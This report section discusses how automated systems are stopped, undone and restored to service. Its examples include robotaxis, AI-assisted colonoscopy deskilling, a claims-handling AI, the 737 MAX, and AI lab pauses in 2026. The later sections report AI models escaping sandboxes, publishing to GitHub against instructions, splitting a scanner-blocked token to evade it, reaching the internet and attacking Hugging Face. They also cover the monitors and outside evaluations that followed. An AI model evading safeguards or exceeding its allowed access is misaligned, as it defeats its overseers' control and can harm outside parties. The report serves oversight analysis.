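SAE International, the engineering society that defines the levels of driving automation, uses the term "minimal risk condition" for a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. Under UN Regulation 157, which covers cars that keep themselves in a motorway lane, the car first signals the driver to take over. If the driver doesn't respond, the car normally waits at least ten seconds and then slows to a stop in its lane, with a target of braking no harder than 4 metres per second squared. A driverless taxi has no driver to take over, so it has to reach the minimal risk condition by itself.

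Whether stopping is safe depends on where and when it happens. In 2023, a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian while trying to pull over after a collision, although pulling over is often the right response. Cruise later recalled 950 cars to change their software so that they would stay still after some crashes.

Stopping can also be safe for one car but harmful when many cars do it at once. When a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco in December 2025, some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at junctions and blocked traffic. Waymo said its cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes asked remote staff to confirm, and that during the blackout they sent so many requests at once that replies were slow.

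Stopping a software agent can leave its work half finished. Knight Capital would have limited its losses by disconnecting its trading program earlier, but it would still have held the shares the program had already bought. The safe state for a trading agent therefore includes cancelled orders and a plan for its open positions. An agent moving a database should finish or reverse the current step before it stops, if the step is short and the agent itself is not the danger.

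### Human staff, and how skill fades

People can handle cases that no simple rule covers, but they lose skill if software does the work. The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that began using AI at the end of 2021 to highlight possible growths. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors who took part had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

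Before the doctors began using AI, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 procedures. Afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of 648 procedures done without AI, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If the patients in the two periods were alike, the doctors would have missed adenomas in about 60 more patients per 1,000.

But the patients may have differed, because the study compared two periods and did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI. The researchers adjusted for age and sex, which cannot remove every difference. The centres also became busier, with colonoscopies rising from 795 to 1,382, including the 734 AI-assisted procedures, so tired or hurried doctors are another possible explanation. Doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of the assisted procedures, a lower rate than they had achieved with no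 AI at all a few months earlier. AI may have made up for only part of a loss of skill, or something else may have lowered detection for everyone.

A trial that randomly assigned doctors to periods with and without AI, then tested them all unassisted, would distinguish between these explanations. No such trial appears to have been published in 2026. The Polish result is a good reason to measure unassisted skill, but not a reliable estimate of how fast skill fades.

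Pilots provide older evidence about which skills fade. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner and colleagues (2014) put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and took away parts of the automation. The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand fairly well, but they had more trouble tracking their position, deciding what to do next and recognising instrument failures. A claims handler might likewise remember how to enter a payment but no longer notice an implausible invoice.

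The usual remedies are practice, work reserved for people, and staffing rules. The table shows their estimated cost to the insurer, at £100 a day for each of its four handlers.

| Remedy | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Drill: people decide every claim for one day a month | £400 a month | An ordinary day may include no floods or frauds |
| Reserved cases: people decide a random 10% of claims unaided | £40 a day | Rare kinds of claim seldom come up |
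| Call-back rule: four trained people work elsewhere in the company but must return within a day | Retraining, and the work they leave behind | The flood that stops the system may also keep them busy elsewhere |
| Full standby: four handlers do nothing else | £400 a day | It uses up everything the system saves |

Drills and reserved cases cost the insurer little, so it has little reason to skip them. Reserved cases also show how often people get claims wrong, which the insurer needs to know before it can judge the system. But practice without AI may not be enough to maintain handlers' skills. The Polish doctors still did nearly half of their procedures without AI, so if AI did cause the decline, unaided work alone didn't prevent it. Handlers probably also need to find out which of their decisions were wrong. The insurer could mix difficult old claims into each drill and review the answers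 with handlers the same afternoon.

Of the remedies, managers are most likely to cut a staffing rule, because trained people look idle while the system works. The grant should therefore set a minimum number of handlers and require the claims department to replace anyone who leaves. The department could still meet that minimum with people who have forgotten the work, so the board should base the number on drill results. If four handlers clear only 600 claims on a drill day, the insurer needs seven people or a better simple rule.

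### Stopping is different from undoing

A fallback takes over future decisions but does not undo past ones. Someone still has to find the wrong decisions, correct them and compensate the people they hurt. How much of this is possible depends on the action taken.

The Business Times' *Agentic AI needs an undo button* proposes that recoverability should determine how much autonomy companies give AI agents. It starts from incidents in July and August 2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that models under test had reached outside systems, and argues that too much authority can turn an overlooked weakness into a real-world action. Tomašev and colleagues' stricter limits for irreversible actions follow the same reasoning. For the claims system, the proposal might look like this:

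| Action | How long the insurer can undo it | What it cannot recover | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft a letter | Until someone sends it | Almost nothing | Acts alone |
| Refuse a £150 claim | Months, by paying later | Hardship while the claimant waits | Acts alone, with an easy appeal |
| Pay a £300 claim | Until the money leaves the bank | Money that a fraudster has moved on | Acts alone, after a delay |
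| Send a medical file to another company | Never | The claimant's privacy | A person approves |

Being able to undo an action helps only if someone notices the mistake in time. Railway's 48-hour hold on deletions suits a customer who will quickly miss a database. In the earlier example, the insurer checked every decision and needed 2.3 days to stop a system whose error rate had risen to 3%. If it had also held every payment and refusal for 48 hours, it could have cancelled the last two days' decisions before they took effect, and only about six of the 46 extra errors would have gone out. If it had relied on one clerk's rechecks and taken 15 days to find the problem, most of the errors would already have taken effect. The hold would also make every honest claimant wait two more days.

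Undoing an action does not always undo its consequences. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that was looking for faster ways to train a small language model in a public contest. OpenAI had told the model to post results only to an internal Slack channel, but it spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and then published its method on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record submissions cited it, including one by Anthropic's Opus 4.7.

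Recoverability is also a poor guide to actions that do little harm individually but a lot in bulk. An insurer can reverse any single wrong refusal, but reversing 10,000 would take months of staff time, and some claimants would have moved or died, so a daily limit on volume is still necessary. The agent must also have no access to the backups or logs the insurer would need to undo its work.

### How the 737 MAX returned to service

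A suspended system has no chance to make mistakes, so the grantor can't judge whether it is fit to return by how long it has been suspended. Someone has to find the cause of the problem, fix it, test the fix and decide that the result is good enough. The best-documented example of this process comes from aviation.

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high, and a program called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The pilots were the fallback, and Boeing had assumed that they would recognise and counter such a fault within about four seconds. The US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the aircraft on 13 March 2019, two days after China did, and lifted its order on 18 November 2020.

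The FAA set conditions for both the software and the pilots who serve as its fallback. The new MCAS compares two sensors, acts only once each time they both show the nose too high, and cannot overpower the pilots. Airlines had to install the software, reroute some wiring, test the sensors and fly each aircraft without passengers before it returned to service. Pilots had to train in a simulator. The FAA also did the final inspection of newly built aircraft itself instead of delegating it to Boeing. It lifted the grounding order for every aircraft on the same day, but each aircraft and each pilot had to qualify separately.

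The FAA had approved the original design and left much of the checking to Boeing, so other countries had reason to doubt its judgement. The FAA published the proposed conditions in August 2020 and took comments for 45 days. Canada and the European Union reviewed the changes themselves and approved them in January 2021, with conditions of their own. China approved them in December 2021, and its airlines resumed passenger flights in January 2023. The public could check less than these regulators could. Flyers Rights, a passengers' group, sued for the technical documents, but an American appeals court ruled in 2023 that the FAA could withhold them as confidential business information.

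In January 2024 a panel blew off a 737 MAX 9 in flight because the bolts meant to hold it were missing. The 2020 conditions for returning the MAX to service had dealt with the cause of the two crashes, but this was a separate fault in Boeing's factory. A return to service shows that a known problem has been fixed. The grantor still has to watch for others, and the weeks after an AI system's authority is restored are a sensible time to check more of its decisions than usual.

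### OpenAI's three pauses

OpenAI suspended and restored some of its own models' authority three times in 2026, and each time it also judged whether the conditions for restoring it had been met.

In the earliest pause, OpenAI suspended internal access to the model that had published its method on GitHub. In another task, a scanner had blocked the model from using a password-like token, so the model split the token in two, disguised the pieces and reassembled them while its program ran. Each step could look acceptable, although the whole sequence broke the rules. After pausing access, OpenAI trained the model to remember instructions for longer and built a monitor that reviews the whole session and can pause it. The monitor alerts the user, who decides whether the model may continue.

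To decide whether to restore access, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. It reports that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour and missed only low-severity cases. One miss was a command to end every process the model was allowed to end on a machine, which did no damage because it timed out. An evaluator with less stake in the result might have rated the command by what it would have done if it had finished running.

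Replaying old failures is a necessary but limited test of safeguards. If they catch 30 out of 30 replayed failures, they might still miss up to 10% of similar ones, by the rule of three, and the test gives no estimate for new kinds. With so little evidence, OpenAI reasonably restored only limited internal access. On 20 July it wrote that it had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since restoring access. But its wider monitoring had just taken eleven and a half days to catch the agents that attacked Hugging Face, so seeing no problems was only mildly reassuring.

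After that attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Each workload could resume only once it met new security standards. A significant number had not yet qualified when OpenAI announced the pause on 18 August, and it was moving safety and alignment work to the new environments first. Its largest planned training run remained on hold while it used smaller runs to test the models' behaviour and the safeguards. This resembles the return of the 737 MAX in that each workload had to qualify separately, but no regulator checked the results. Forlini (2026) wrote in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that it was difficult to tell whether the new safeguards were adequate because OpenAI had not yet published key details of the attack.

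The September pause had the clearest conditions. On 20 September, an agent in training found a gap in the filter that was supposed to keep it off the live internet. OpenAI stopped that run and later paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* reports that OpenAI could resume only after confirming that it had closed the gap and attacking its own defences in further tests. OpenAI also decided never to resume training the model involved, even though the training had correctly penalised the behaviour. In this report's terms, OpenAI revoked that model's authority and suspended the others'.

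The tests were demanding enough to expose previously unknown flaws, which teams of AI agents used to escape their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed these flaws and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI claimed only that its tests had revealed no easy way for agents to get online unnoticed. This does not rule out a difficult way, or an easy one that the monitors would notice.

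OpenAI also reduced what the models could access. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed with internet access barred, and OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes offline environments for training and evaluation. This is a better fix than closing one gap, because an agent that gets past a filter still faces other barriers to reaching the internet. OpenAI could resume training under these tighter limits without having to show that the models' behaviour had improved.

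### Whether outsiders could check

OpenAI published its account of the September repairs on 23 October, 22 days after training had resumed, so outsiders could not object beforehand. OpenAI had worked with the security company CrowdStrike to validate its understanding of the Hugging Face incident, and METR and Redwood Research had separately investigated the agents' behaviour. Both inquiries were about what had gone wrong, not whether it was safe to resume training.

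METR and Redwood's review of OpenAI's monitoring came closer, but it covered neither the expanded system nor the later fixes. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it removed. Some secrecy is sensible, since a full list of weaknesses would help attackers. A regulator could read such a report in confidence, as aviation regulators read Boeing's data, but no outside body had to approve OpenAI's return to training.

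Anthropic's pause was narrower than OpenAI's. On 19 August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's position that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Twelve days later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic disclosed that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Sorting environments by risk lets a company restart the safer ones early, so a pause holds up less work and managers have less reason to avoid one. This works only if the sorting is right. In a passage quoted by the blogger Alderson, Anthropic admitted that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed environments as false alarms, which kept those environments in training longer. A second reviewer should therefore check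 any decision to clear a flagged environment, at least until the company knows how often the first reviewer is wrong.

Outside checks on OpenAI have since become somewhat stronger. On 16 November it signed agreements with four independent assessors, including Apollo Research, which tests whether models try to undermine human control. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) says that six Apollo staff will spend four months inside OpenAI and may publicly explain the limits of their work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of Sam Altman's pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees. The gap in access matters most during a restoration, when an evaluator needs to see the workloads that failed the new tests as well as those that passed. If OpenAI keeps Apollo's staff from seeing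 the failures, they can at least tell the public.
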